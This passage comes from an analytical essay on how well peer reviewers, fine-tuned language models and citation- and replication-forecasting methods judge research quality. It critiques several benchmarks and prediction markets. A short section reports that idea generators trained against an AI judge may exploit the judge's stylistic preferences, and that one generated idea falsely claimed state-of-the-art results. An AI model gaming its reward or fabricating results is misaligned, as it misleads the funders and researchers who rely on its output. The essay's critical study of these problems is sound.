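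Range restriction also explains part of this, because the accepted papers are only the top quarter by score. If the correlation of 0.22 reflects one trend across all submissions, the overall correlation would be about 0.30 and the correlation among accepted papers about 0.15. The observed 0.05 is about two standard errors lower, so there's some evidence that reviewers were worse at judging the top papers, though the evidence is weaker than the raw correlations suggest. A correlation of 0.30 corresponds to about 60% accuracy on random pairs of submissions.

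The conference hadn't asked reviewers to predict citations, though. Its main score covered rigour and clarity as well as importance. Reviewers were asked separately whether a paper might have a major impact, and their answers correlated with the citations of accepted papers at 0.16. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear papers make reviewers confident and also attract citations. If so, the reviewers had useful information about future impact that their verdicts didn't reflect.

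### What reviewers miss

The best-known evidence that reviewers miss great work comes from medicine. Siler, Lee and Bero followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals in 2003 and 2004. They compared the citations of accepted manuscripts with those of rejected ones that other journals later published (quoted in Bloom, *Peer review and gatekeeping*, 2014). According to a summary in Chinese, 生物360's *分析科学同行评审的有效性* (2015), manuscripts with lower review scores later received fewer citations, as did those that editors had rejected without review. But it also reports that the journals had rejected the 14 most-cited manuscripts, 12 of them without sending them to reviewers. Siler called this "shocking", according to Legally Sociable's *Many top-cited papers initially rejected by good journals* (2014).

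The result is less shocking given that the journals reject nearly everything. If they accepted one manuscript in fifteen, 14 manuscripts drawn at random would all be rejects about 38% of the time. The result therefore doesn't show that the journals were worse than chance at spotting great work, though it is evidence that they weren't much better. Under the normal model, editors with 60% pairwise accuracy would have accepted roughly a fifth of manuscripts this successful, and would have rejected all 14 only about 3% of the time. The result also provides little evidence about reviewers, since editors made most of these rejections alone.

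Peer review looks better in economics. Card and DellaVigna studied submissions to economics journals. Economists usually circulate drafts before publication, so a paper can attract citations even if the journal rejects it. According to Clancy's summary of their results in *What does peer review know?*, papers with better reviews were more likely to be among the most-cited 2%. Better reviews also predicted more citations among rejected papers.

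Besides missing a few great papers through random error, reviewers may systematically mark down a certain kind of work. To test for systematic errors, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues worked with a US medical school to redesign a grant competition on endocrine-related disease (*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, 2016). They randomly assigned each of 142 reviewers 15 of the 150 proposals. Reviewers and applicants didn't know each other's identities.

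Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, by up to 1.1 points on a ten-point scale. Because reviewers were assigned at random, the closeness itself caused the lower scores. Boudreau and colleagues think that experts notice more flaws. A funder can partly correct for this by checking how close each reviewer is to the topic. Using only the closest experts would have moved proposals by more than 30 places in the ranking on average.

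The most novel proposals also received lower scores, by a similar amount. Scores rose with novelty at first but fell at the highest levels, so reviewers seemed to prefer moderate novelty. Boudreau and colleagues couldn't assign novelty at random, and they acknowledge that very novel proposals may have worse prospects on average. Even then, a funder may want them, because a proposal that will probably fail might still change a field. Such a proposal deserves a high score for its potential despite a low one for its likely result.

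If the low scores are a mistake, adding reviewers won't fix it, because the new reviewers will share the tendency. Li and Agha's results are somewhat reassuring, since good NIH scores predicted the most-cited papers even better than they predicted citations in general. But their data include only funded grants, so any unusual proposals that reviewers rejected would be missing.

### Training models to predict the verdict

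A model that could predict reviewers' verdicts would be fast and cheap to run, and it might average out the noise in individual reviewers' judgments. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) took a similar approach in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, but trained language models on the standing of the journal that published each paper rather than on review scores. They reasoned that a field's journals combine thousands of noisy individual judgments into a more consistent ranking.

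They built a test for each of eight social sciences:

1. Experts sorted a field's journals into four tiers, called exceptional, strong, fair and limited.
2. The team collected articles published after June 2025, with equal numbers from each tier. Management had 120 articles from 19 journals, and the other fields had 200 articles each.
3. They turned every article into a short pitch containing only its research question and theoretical framing. They removed the methods, results, authors and journal name, so that a judge would have to rely on the idea.
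4. The judge had to name the tier of the journal that had published the article. Guessing gets 25%.

The team then fine-tuned several models, training them further on examples of the task. For management, they used 4,479 earlier pitches labelled with their tiers. They also asked 48 journal editors and editorial board members, 174 junior researchers and 11 of the leading general-purpose models of March 2026 to judge the same 120 pitches.

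| Judge of the management pitches | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| General-purpose models, average of 11 | 31.1% |
| Best general-purpose model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 38.8% |
| Individual editors and board members, average | 36.2% |
| Their majority vote | 41.6% |
| Junior researchers' majority vote | 40.8% |
| Best fine-tuned model (Qwen3-4B) | 59.2% |

The winning model is small enough to train in about an hour on a single high-end chip. In the other fields, which had no human judges, the best fine-tuned models scored from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. Seniority, confidence and familiarity with the topic didn't predict which human experts did well.

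The human vote was weaker than it could have been. Each pitch received only about three expert ratings, and Gong and colleagues left out 31 of the 120 pitches because the vote was tied. The experts also had not studied thousands of labelled examples, so they had to guess where the team had drawn the lines between tiers. They chose the same label barely more often than expected by chance, with a kappa of 0.05. When the analysis gave partial credit for near misses, agreement rose to 0.31, similar to that of reviewers in the repeated-review experiments. The experts broadly agreed on which ideas were better but used the labels differently.

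The general-purpose models had an even more serious problem with labels. Six of the 11 never put a pitch in the lowest tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of pitches in one tier. But the models could rank ideas fairly well by journal tier. In Gong and colleagues' pairwise test, which asked only which of two pitches came from the higher tier, three of the general-purpose models got between 74.0% and 78.7% right. GPT-4.1 scored 76.0% before fine-tuning and 84.3% after. These results suggest that the models have some evaluative judgment, although Gong and colleagues conclude that they lack it. Much of what fine-tuning added on the four-tier test was probably knowledge of where the boundaries between tiers lay.

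Reasoning at length didn't help. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 31.2% across the eight fields when it reasoned first and 32.3% when it answered directly. The team also trained a model to reason about the management pitches using reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. That model scored 40.3%, far below the models that had learned from labelled examples.

### Confidence in the verdict

In every field, the fine-tuned models were more confident on average when they were right than when they were wrong, which wasn't true of the human experts in management. For the best-calibrated type of model, stated confidence differed from accuracy by about 9 percentage points on average. For GPT-5.5 the gap was 63 points, because it was nearly certain of answers that were mostly wrong.

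Good calibration makes a model useful even if its overall accuracy is modest, since an editor could accept its confident judgments and send the rest to human reviewers. The fine-tuned models were right 94.6% of the time, averaged over fields and models, on the tenth of pitches where they were most confident. But that is only 12 or 20 pitches in each field's test. The difference in confidence between right and wrong answers was also smallest in management, the one field where Gong and colleagues could compare models with people.

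### Whether journal tier measures good ideas

The main objection to this work is that journal tier measures prestige and conformity. Top journals favour certain topics, theories and styles, and authors send papers where they expect them to fit. A model could learn these conventions without learning anything about which ideas are worth pursuing.

Gong and colleagues accept part of this. They call the tier a proxy for how a field evaluates work, not a measure of merit, and they warn that models may inherit a bias towards incremental research and dominant theories. They propose using the models to sort submissions and having people decide the uncertain cases. They also argue that journal tier is a better label than citations, which Tong and colleagues used, because tier records the selection decision, while citations take years to accumulate and depend partly on the journal's prestige.

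They argue that the models don't rely on superficial cues, because models without fine-tuning score near chance and would do better if such cues were enough. This argument is weak, because a model can't use a cue until it has learned which tier the cue goes with, and it learns that from the labelled examples. For example, if one lower-tier journal publishes mostly on a particular subject, fine-tuning would teach the model to mark down papers on that subject. A stronger test would train a model on some journals and test it on different ones in the same tiers.

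Their other tests gave mixed results. When they cut the management pitches to short statements of the idea, the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, but the smaller GPT-4.1-nano fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, so it had evidently depended on details of the longer text. A model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 still scored 46.7% on the new ones, which suggests that the standards it learned are fairly stable. But even the best model trained on management averaged only 37.9% in the other seven fields, and a general sense of what makes a good idea should have transferred better than that.

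The articles in the test are too recent for citations to show whether the models' high ratings were deserved. The NeurIPS data allow a rough estimate of how well a perfect predictor of verdicts could predict citations. Review scores there correlated with later citations at about 0.30 over all submissions, after correcting for range restriction. A model that learned the reviewers' shared opinion, without the noise of any one committee, would raise this to about 0.40. It would pick the more-cited of two random submissions about 63% of the time, compared with 60% for a single committee.

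## Forecasting citations

Review scores at NeurIPS correlated only weakly with later citations, so some researchers have used citations as the outcome label instead. A judge predicts how many citations a paper will receive, or which of two papers will receive more. The main attraction is that citation databases cover millions of papers, so an examiner can easily build hundreds of thousands of comparisons.

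Older forecasting models extrapolate from the citations a paper has already received. Newer ones, mostly language models, use only text such as the title and abstract. Forecasting from text is closer to what a director does when choosing among proposals, since a proposal has no citations yet.

### Why citations are a doubtful proxy

Citation counts are useful because they pool the opinions of many researchers who know the subject, each of whom found the paper worth mentioning. They also correlate with other signs of influence. *SCIIMPACT* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which papers mentioned in patents or the media were 5 to 18 times as likely as a random paper to become high-impact.

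Citation counts depend on much besides the value of the work. If a field cites only its own papers and publishes the same number every year, the average paper receives as many citations as it has references, so fields with longer reference lists have higher counts. Counts are also higher in growing fields. If a field grows by 20% a year and mostly cites papers about four years old, it publishes roughly twice as many papers now as it did when the cited papers came out, so the average paper receives about twice as many citations as it would without growth. A mediocre paper in a fast-growing field can therefore receive more citations than an excellent paper in a slow-growing one.

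*Long-term Scientific Impact Revisited* (2021) lists the reputation of the authors and the journal among the reasons people cite a paper. *Predicting the long-term citation impact of recent publications* (2015) forecasts a paper's long-term citations from only its early citations and the journal's impact factor (the average citation rate of the journal's recent papers). *The Matthew effect in empirical data*, a review of how success breeds success, mentions research in which even criticised papers turned out to have high impact.

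Wang, Song and Barabási (2013) found in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact* that early and long-term citations correlate for most papers, but not for those that eventually receive the most. In one of their examples, citations to work on random networks by the mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi rose sharply four decades after it was published, when network science emerged.

Nobody knows how closely citations track value. As a rough illustration, suppose the two correlate at 0.5 and a judge's forecasts are related to value only through citations. Under the normal model, a perfect forecaster of citations would pick the more valuable of two papers 67% of the time. A judge who picks the more cited paper 77% of the time would pick the more valuable one 62% of the time.

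### Forecasts from early citations

Wang and colleagues also built a well-known model of how citations accumulate. In it, papers with many citations are more visible and so attract more, interest fades with age, and each paper has a "fitness" that represents how strongly the research community responds to it. Together these assumptions give a formula for a paper's total citations at time t after publication:

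citations = 30 × [exp(λ × Φ((ln t − μ)/σ)) − 1]

Here λ is the paper's fitness relative to other papers, μ sets how soon the citations arrive, σ sets how slowly they die away, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The 30 is an assumed average number of references per paper. As time passes, Φ approaches 1, so the lifetime total depends only on λ. A paper ends up with about 52 citations if λ = 1 and about 192 if λ = 2.

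The formula also implies that early luck compounds. Ten extra citations soon after publication, perhaps because the author is famous, grow into a final lead of 10 × exp(λ), which is 27 citations if λ = 1 and 74 if λ = 2.

Wang and colleagues made forecasts by fitting the model's three parameters to a paper's first five years of citations. For physics papers from the 1960s, the actual count 25 years later fell within the predicted range 93.5% of the time. Wang, Mei and Hicks repeated the analysis in *Comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"* (2014) and found that early citations alone gave better forecasts. For 14.75% of papers, the fitted value of λ was above 10, which implies an implausible 660,000 citations or more. The model's creators replied in *Response to comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"* (2014) that these errors came from overfitting, which standard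 methods prevent, and that even without those methods their model beat the forecast based on early citations alone.

A forecast that needs five years of citation data doesn't test research judgment. Wang and colleagues deliberately avoid judging a paper's intrinsic value and define its fitness by the community's response.

*Learning on knowledge graph dynamics provides an early warning of impactful research* (Weis and Jacobson, 2021) presents DELPHI, a machine-learning system designed to spot important papers sooner. Weis and Jacobson trained it on publication records from 42 life-science journals. It uses patterns in the early spread of a paper's ideas to predict whether they will become widespread. In a blinded test on past work, DELPHI identified 19 of 20 seminal biotechnologies from 1980 to 2014. Weis and Jacobson also named 50 papers from 2018 that DELPHI predicted would reach the top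 5% on their measure of impact.

Weis suggested that DELPHI could help funders decide what to invest in. The tool "proved controversial", according to Nature's *Frosty reception for algorithm that predicts research papers' impact* (2021). Finding 19 of 20 known successes means little without a count of false alarms, because a system that flagged every paper would find all 20. The 42 journals include *Nature*, *Cell* and *The Lancet*, whose editors had already done much of the selecting. A widely used forecast could also make itself come true, because the papers it ranked highly would attract money and attention, and then citations.

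### Whether the skill belongs to the person

If some scientists choose problems better than others, their papers should consistently do better. In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016) looked for such patterns in the careers of 2,887 physicists and scientists in several other fields. After accounting for scientists' tendency to publish more when they are young, they found that a scientist's most-cited paper was equally likely to come at any point in their career.

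Sinatra and colleagues model a paper's citations over ten years as the product of luck and Q, a number specific to the scientist. Luck varies from paper to paper but has the same distribution for everyone, while Q stays about the same throughout a career. They estimate Q by averaging the logarithms of the citation counts of a scientist's papers, subtracting the average logarithm of luck and taking the exponential of the result. A scientist with twice the Q gets twice as many citations per paper on average.

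Measuring Q takes many papers. Suppose, for illustration, that Q accounts for a fifth of the variation in log citations and luck for the rest. With one paper from each of two scientists, the scientist with the higher Q would have the more cited paper about 65% of the time. With 20 papers from each, that scientist would have the higher average log citations about 87% of the time.

A stable Q suggests that something lasting about scientists or their circumstances affects how well their papers do, as we would expect if research judgment were a stable trait. It fits less well with Nanda's view that people learn taste from experience, since their best papers should then come late. But judgment may improve with experience while something else declines, such as energy or familiarity with new methods, and the two effects could cancel out.

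We can't tell from Q whether the lasting factor is judgment, because Q would be just as stable if it came from technical skill, clear writing, a rich laboratory, a famous name or a field with long reference lists. Sinatra and colleagues report that their model also predicts prizes, so Q reflects more than citation habits, but prize committees may respond to fame and resources too. *Analyzing and predicting success of professional musicians* applies the same formula to musicians, using Spotify popularity in place of citations, so the formula isn't specific to research.

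Judgment is hard to isolate because the same scientist usually chose each project and carried it out. To isolate it, someone would have to give the same team projects chosen by different scientists and compare the results.

### Training a judge on citations

Tong and colleagues trained language models to forecast citations from text alone, and call the result Scientific Judge. They proceeded as follows:

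1. They took 2.1 million papers posted to the preprint server arXiv up to the end of 2024 and paired papers from the same subfield and a similar date.
2. They kept a pair only if one paper had at least 8 more citations than the other and the gap was at least 30% of the higher count. This left 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.
3. A model read the two titles, abstracts and dates, reasoned in writing and picked a paper. It made eight attempts at each pair and received a reward of 1 for picking the more-cited paper and 0 otherwise. Training then made the kinds of reasoning that had earned above-average rewards more likely.
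4. They tested the models on 1,000 pairs of papers that were not in the training set. The gap in these pairs was at least 32 citations and at least half of the higher count.

The best trained model, built on Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, got 82.7% of the pairs right, up from 69.7% before training. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking, without any special training, got 81.6%. The standard error of each score is about 1.2 points, so the two are effectively tied. GPT-5.4 did better in computer science, and the trained model did better in mathematics and physics.

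The rule that a model must be right in both orders lowers these scores. If Tong and colleagues had shown each pair once, in random order, the trained model would have scored between 83% and 91%.

These are high scores, but the task is easier than choosing among proposals. One paper in each pair has at least twice as many citations as the other, and abstracts usually report results. A judge who reads that a new method beat all its rivals is predicting how people will receive finished work, rather than judging beforehand whether the project is worth starting.

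The main test also allows hindsight about topics. A model that trains on many pairs from 2017 can learn which topics from that year drew many citations, and apply this to other 2017 papers. So Tong and colleagues added a test on 904 pairs of papers from 2025, all later than the training papers. The 30B model scored 83.1%, up from 71.7% before training. In 194 of these pairs, the papers date from September to December 2025, after the untrained model was released, so the model can't have remembered how researchers received them. It scored 81.4% on those pairs, up from 69.6% before training.

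This is good evidence of real forecasting, though only over a short period. Tong and colleagues counted the citations in July 2026, about 7 to 19 months after the papers appeared. Their training labels apparently date from around December 2025 and already reflect what researchers were citing that year, so the judge had to predict only a small change in which research was popular.

Without further training, the judge also predicted other measures of reception. It picked the paper with the higher review scores at ICLR in 88.5% of 611 pairs, and the paper with more online attention, as measured by Altmetric scores, in 86.3% of 599 pairs. The ICLR pairs were easier than random pairs, because each matched a paper from the top tenth by review score with one from the bottom tenth. Under the normal model, 88.5% on these pairs corresponds to roughly 65% on random pairs, or a few points more after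 allowing for the stricter scoring. In biology, which was absent from the training data, the judge got 70.6% of 160 pairs right. That was nine more pairs than before training, a difference that could be due to chance.

### How other tests compare

SciImpact, a benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, has 215,928 pairs covering seven measures of impact, including prizes, patents and downloads. In the 43,309 citation pairs, both papers come from the same field and year, both have at least ten citations, and one has at least twice as many as the other. OpenAI's o4-mini got 68.8% right. The small Qwen3-4B model got 63.0%, and 69.9% after fine-tuning on all seven measures.

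These scores are well below those of Tong and colleagues, partly because the models are weaker. Range restriction probably also lowers the scores, since the papers come from the top 100 venues in each field and the ten-citation minimum removes most of the weak papers that remain.

SciImpact's citation pairs date from 2001 to 2020, so the models may have read about the papers' success. Zhu and colleagues argue that memory can't be the main explanation because fine-tuning would then add little, but fine-tuning could also teach a model to make better use of what it remembers. They acknowledge that some of the models' accuracy may come from recognizing papers rather than forecasting. For example, untuned models averaged 73.7% at telling a Nobel-winning paper from another paper by the same laureate, and they suspect that wide discussion of the winning papers helped.

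In *Proof of Time*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) took more care to prevent leaks. They gave models an offline collection of records about papers from 2021 to 2024. In one task, a model had to predict which of four papers from the same 2025 language-processing conference would have the most citations by November 2025. Ye and colleagues set the evidence cutoff at January 2025, or September for GPT-5.2, whose training data run later.

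Letting the models search the records with software tools raised accuracy on the citation tasks by about 10 percentage points, but these runs often used 10 to 100 times as much text. The right answers may not always have come from good reasoning, since another model that reviewed the logs of tool-using runs across the whole benchmark noted luck or guessing in 43% of the correct runs.

Both of these tests show the models complete abstracts. Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, tried to hide the results by having a language model extract the research goal and the proposed idea from 100,000 computer science papers. They used half of these papers to train and test a judge, which had to place each idea in one of five bands, from almost no citations a year to 40 or more. Guessing gets about 20% right. GPT-5 got 27.7%, and an 8B model that Kale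 and colleagues fine-tuned got 48.0%.

The fine-tuned model's forecasts had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the true bands, equivalent to about 78% accuracy on pairs. Kale and colleagues chose nearly equal numbers of papers from each band, though very few papers get 40 citations a year. Citation rates therefore vary much more in their sample than in the literature, which raises the correlation, so 0.76 is less impressive than it would be on a random sample. The training and test papers also come from the same years, so the model could again learn with hindsight which topics had done well.

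TastyBench, the early test that distinguished strategic from tactical taste, hid the papers' results and also kept their topic nearly constant. It used 38 papers from early 2024 on improving language models' reasoning with reinforcement learning, all with at least 20 citations. It ranked them by citation velocity, which is how fast each paper gained citations in its first 15 months. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all predicted this ranking about equally poorly from the papers' core ideas. When Gemini could read the introductions and methods, which often hint at the results, its ranking had a correlation of 0.525 with the true one, equivalent to ordering about 68% of pairs correctly.

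These models failed even though leakage could have helped them, since the papers were more than a year old when the models came out. But with only 38 papers, a test would fail to detect a true correlation of 0.3 more than half the time.

| Test | Task | Results hidden? | Time to collect citations | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues, main test | Pick from a pair, both orders (chance 25%) | No | About a year or more | GPT-5.4 81.6%, trained model 82.7% |
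| Tong and colleagues, 2025 papers | Same | No | 7 to 19 months | Trained model 83.1% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Pick from a pair (chance 50%) | No | About 5 to 24 years | o4-mini 68.8%, tuned model 69.9% |
| Ye and colleagues | Pick from four, rank or sort into ranges | No | Less than a year | Tools add about 10 points |
| Kale and colleagues | Pick one of five bands (chance 20%) | Yes | 1 to 16 years | GPT-5 27.7%, tuned model 48.0% |
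| TastyBench | Rank 38 papers | Yes | 15 months | Little or no skill |

If a test uses papers old enough to have collected citations for many years, the models may already know about those papers. Tests on new papers avoid this problem but measure only early reception, and early citations are least informative about the most important work, where good judgment would be most valuable.

None of these studies reports how well people do on the same task. The closest human figure is the roughly 60% accuracy implied by NeurIPS review scores, but that figure is for random pairs of submissions, many of which are near-ties.

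### Whether the judge only learns what is popular

Kale and colleagues object that Tong and colleagues' judge compares papers with different goals. The judge may therefore succeed based on which topic is more popular, or how confidently an abstract presents its results, without assessing the ideas.

Knowing which topics will be popular has some value. Recognising a promising area before others do is part of problem choice, and Hamming would have counted it as a strength. But joining an obvious trend adds less, because other groups will probably do the same work anyway. A paper in a crowded area can collect many citations even if the field would have lost little without it.

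Tong and colleagues tried to rule out the simplest form of the objection with their set of 245 topic-matched pairs. They converted each title and abstract into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then paired papers from the same subfield and year whose lists were similar. The models gained 8 to 12 points on this set and the same-author set, less than on the main test, where the 4B model gained 19.2 points and the 30B model 13.0. The 4B model's gain shrank by more than a third. Some of that drop may have other causes, since the same-author pairs could have smaller citation gaps. But the judge still improved on both sets, so it evidently learned more than which broad topics are popular.

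But two papers with similar abstracts can differ in how fashionable their methods are. A more direct check would be to forecast each paper's citations from the average count of the most similar recent papers. If that crude rule got 80% of pairs right, the judge's 83% would be little evidence of judgment. Tong and colleagues compare their judge only with other language models.

They also trained some models on computer science papers alone. Knowing what is popular in computer science shouldn't help much in physics, so any improvement there must come from something more general. Qwen3-30B gained 6.5 points in physics this way, compared with 16.8 when the training data included physics, so most of its gain depended on knowledge of the field. But Qwen2.5-32B scored 79.1% in physics when trained without physics pairs and 79.4% when trained with them.

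Qwen2.5-32B must have learned something that applies across fields. This could be a sense of which contributions matter, or a simpler rule, such as that widely usable methods are cited more than narrow results. In one example from Tong and colleagues, the 30B judge correctly picks a new optimisation algorithm over a method for generating training data, partly on the grounds that optimisation algorithms will stay relevant for longer. That reason is sensible, but the algorithm came from the team behind Alibaba's widely used Qwen models, which may have mattered more for its citations.

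A judge that had learned only what is popular would also predict online attention, so the judge's success with Altmetric scores doesn't help settle the question. TastyBench comes closest to separating ideas from their topics and results, and the models tested on it failed. A version of TastyBench with several hundred papers would be much more informative than another large test on complete abstracts.

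### Generating ideas for a citation judge

Tong and colleagues also used the 4B version of their judge to train an idea generator, Scientific Thinker. The generator reads a highly cited paper from 2025 and writes eight follow-up ideas, each with a title and abstract. The judge then compares all 28 pairs of ideas, so it doesn't have to give any idea an absolute score. Each idea's reward is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins.

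Three language models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, voted between ideas from the trained 30B generator and from its untrained version. They chose the trained generator's idea for 81.5% of the test papers and for 83.0% of papers published after the training period. When an untrained Qwen3-4B model was the judge during training, the generator still won 73.0% and 70.5% of these comparisons, so about two thirds of the gain over 50% didn't depend on citation data.

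The trained generator also won 54.2% of its comparisons with ideas from the three voting models, up from 30.3% before training. The lead is modest, and the models were voting on comparisons that included their own ideas.

None of the generated ideas was cited, because nobody carried them out. Tong and colleagues defend the voting panel by noting that it picked the more-cited paper in 84.4% of their benchmark pairs. However, published abstracts describe completed work, often with results, so accuracy on them may not carry over to untested ideas. Training against a judge also rewards any writing style the judge rates highly, whether or not the idea is better.

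Kale and colleagues' generator has the same weakness. They trained it with their own citation judge and had three GPT models rate whether each idea was impactful compared with the original paper's idea. Training raised the share rated impactful by majority vote from 30.7% to 51.7%. All three models rated the trained generator higher, but GPT-4.1 rated 81.8% of its ideas impactful and GPT-5.1 only 19.9%.

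One idea that Kale and colleagues present as a success is a system for detecting fake faces. The generated description includes a claim of state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets, although nobody had built the system. Human applicants could learn to make similar claims. Zhu and colleagues warn that if funders or employers relied on impact forecasts, researchers might choose topics and write papers to suit the forecasting model.

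## Prediction markets on whether findings replicate

Replication gives a clearer outcome to predict than citations, which depend on fame and fashion as well as on the quality of the work. A new team repeats a published study with new participants. By the usual standard, the finding replicates if the new result is statistically significant and in the same direction as the original. Since 2012, researchers have run betting markets and surveys on such replications before the results came out.

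### How a replication market works

The economist Robin Hanson proposed that scientists bet on disputed questions, which he thought would produce a more honest consensus. He made the proposal in *Could Gambling Save Science?*, dated to 1990 by *Ideometrics*, a review of ways to evaluate ideas. The economist Anna Dreber recalls in Marginal Revolution's *Gambling can save science* (2015) that Hanson's article "blew us all away". In 2012 she and her colleagues contacted the psychologist Brian Nosek, who added markets to his large project to replicate psychology studies.

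Traders in these markets buy and sell contracts that pay 1 if a finding replicates and 0 if it doesn't. A contract is worth 0.70 on average to someone who thinks the finding has a 70% chance of replicating, so the price can serve as the group's estimate of that probability. The estimate is approximate because prices also depend on how much money traders have and how much they are willing to risk.

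A market with a few dozen traders often has nobody on the other side of a trade. Replication markets therefore use an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy or sell. It sets prices with Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule. If s is the number of contracts the program has sold, minus those it has bought, then:

price = exp(s/b) / (exp(s/b) + 1)

The constant b determines how many contracts it takes to move the price. Suppose b = 100, the price is 0.50 and a trader thinks the true probability is 0.70:

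1. The price reaches 0.70 when s = 100 × ln(0.70/0.30), so the trader buys about 84.7 contracts.
2. Each contract costs slightly more than the last. The total cost is 100 × ln(0.50/0.30), or about 51.1.
3. If the finding replicates, the contracts pay 84.7, a profit of 33.6. If it fails, the trader loses 51.1.
4. If 0.70 is right, the expected gain is 0.70 × 33.6 − 0.30 × 51.1, or about 8.2.

Stopping at 0.60 would give an expected gain of only 6.1, and pushing the price to 0.80 would give 5.4. The trader's expected gain is highest when they move the price to their own estimate. The sponsor funds this incentive by covering the market maker's losses, which can reach 100 × ln 2, or about 69.3, on each finding.

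Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015), in *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, used these settings with $1 contracts and gave each trader $100. Moving one price from 0.50 to 0.70 would have taken half of that. Someone who spread $100 evenly over the 23 findings in the first round could have moved each price only to about 0.52, so a price far from 0.50 required several traders to agree or a few to bet heavily.

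### How well people forecast replications

Replication teams finished 41 of the 44 studies in Dreber and colleagues' markets. A final price above 0.50 counted as a prediction that the finding would replicate, and the markets were right about 29 of the 41 (71%). Traders had also estimated the probabilities in a survey beforehand, and their average estimate was right for 23 of 40 findings (58%). Giving more weight to traders who said they knew the topic lowered this to 50%.

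Only 16 of the 41 findings replicated, so always answering "no" would have been right 61% of the time. But the traders didn't know beforehand that most findings would fail, and their average price was 0.55. Their prices were too high overall but still informative, since a finding priced 0.10 higher was about 10 percentage points more likely to replicate.

Three similar projects followed. Camerer and colleagues (2016) covered experimental economics, Camerer and colleagues (2018) covered social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, and Forsell and colleagues (2019) covered Many Labs 2, in which many laboratories repeated the same psychology studies. Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021) pooled all four projects in *Predicting replicability*. The last two columns of the table convert their rank correlations into pairwise accuracy, where each pair has one finding that replicated and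 one that failed.

| Project | Findings | Replicated | Market right | Survey right | Market, pairs | Survey, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreber 2015 | 40 | 38% | 70% | 58% | 75% | 64% |
| Camerer 2016 | 18 | 61% | 61% | 61% | 68% | 81% |
| Forsell 2019 | 24 | 46% | 75% | 67% | 94% | 92% |
| Camerer 2018 | 21 | 62% | 86% | 86% | 100% | 95% |
| All four | 103 | 49% | 73% | 66% | 83% | 82% |

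In Camerer and colleagues' 2018 project, every finding that replicated had a higher market price than every finding that failed. Three of the 21 forecasts were still wrong, because the price separating the two groups wasn't 0.50. Forecasters were too optimistic across the four projects, where the average price was 0.63 but only 49% of findings replicated. Low prices were more reliable than high ones. Only 3 of the 31 findings priced below 0.50 replicated, while 25 of the other 72 failed.

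Markets were only slightly better than surveys, if at all. The gap between 73% and 66% could be due to chance, and on pairs the two methods were almost equal. Gordon and colleagues found that market prices were significantly closer to the outcomes, with an average absolute error of 0.38 compared with 0.42 for surveys. But absolute error favors extreme forecasts. If a finding has a 0.70 chance of replicating, a forecast of 0.70 has an expected error of 0.42, while a forecast of 1 has an expected error of only 0.30. Market prices were more extreme than survey averages, which could explain some of their advantage. When Gordon and colleagues counted each survey answer as a yes or no vote and used the share of yes votes as the forecast, the survey's error fell to 0.39.

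Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, found much the same with classic studies of social psychology and decision making. Of the 28 findings, 16 replicated, and the market and the survey were each right on 18 (64%). The market had a lower absolute error, but there was no clear difference in squared error, which doesn't reward exaggerated forecasts. The researchers doubt that the small gain from a market justifies its extra cost. The markets may also have improved the survey results, since participants knew when they answered the survey that they would soon be betting.

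### What simple clues and laypeople can do

Forecasters can read the original paper, where the p-value is a strong clue to whether the finding will replicate. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect, so lower values are stronger evidence. In Gordon and colleagues' data, 74% of findings with a p-value of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with 28% of the others. These rates imply that someone who predicted success only for findings with p-values that low would have been right on 75 of the 103, the same number as the markets.

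The markets were better than the p-value rule at ranking findings, getting 83% of pairs right compared with 73% for the rule if ties count as half. Traders therefore used information that the rule doesn't, although some of it may have been just as simple, such as the exact p-value or the sample size.

Statistical models can combine such clues. In *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019) trained models on features of the original studies, including sample and effect sizes, and the models predicted replication with about 70% accuracy. Market traders had been right on 65.5% of the 55 findings that had prices. Altmejd and colleagues call their model a proof of concept because the dataset was small.

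People without scientific training also predict replication better than chance. In a study of 27 findings, laypeople who read a short plain description were right 59% of the time. Accuracy rose to 67% when they also saw a measure of the strength of the statistical evidence, explained in words. Their agreement was informative too. According to Bayesian Spectacles' *Preprint*, a blog post by the researchers, laypeople largely agreed that four of the findings would fail, and all four did. They were divided on 13 others, of which five replicated.

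Experience may not help much either. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science*, a study of claims from COVID-19 preprints, found no significant difference in accuracy between beginners and more experienced participants. If laypeople and beginners come this close to researchers in accuracy, much of the skill is probably common sense about surprising claims and weak evidence, rather than the deep knowledge of a field usually meant by research taste.

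### People and machines in the SCORE programme

The largest test of replication forecasts is SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), which the US defence research agency DARPA funded from 2019. The programme sampled claims from 3,900 social and behavioural science papers published between 2009 and 2018, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). Tyner and colleagues (2026) report in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* that 151 of 274 claims replicated (55%). Counted by paper, 49% of 164 replicated.

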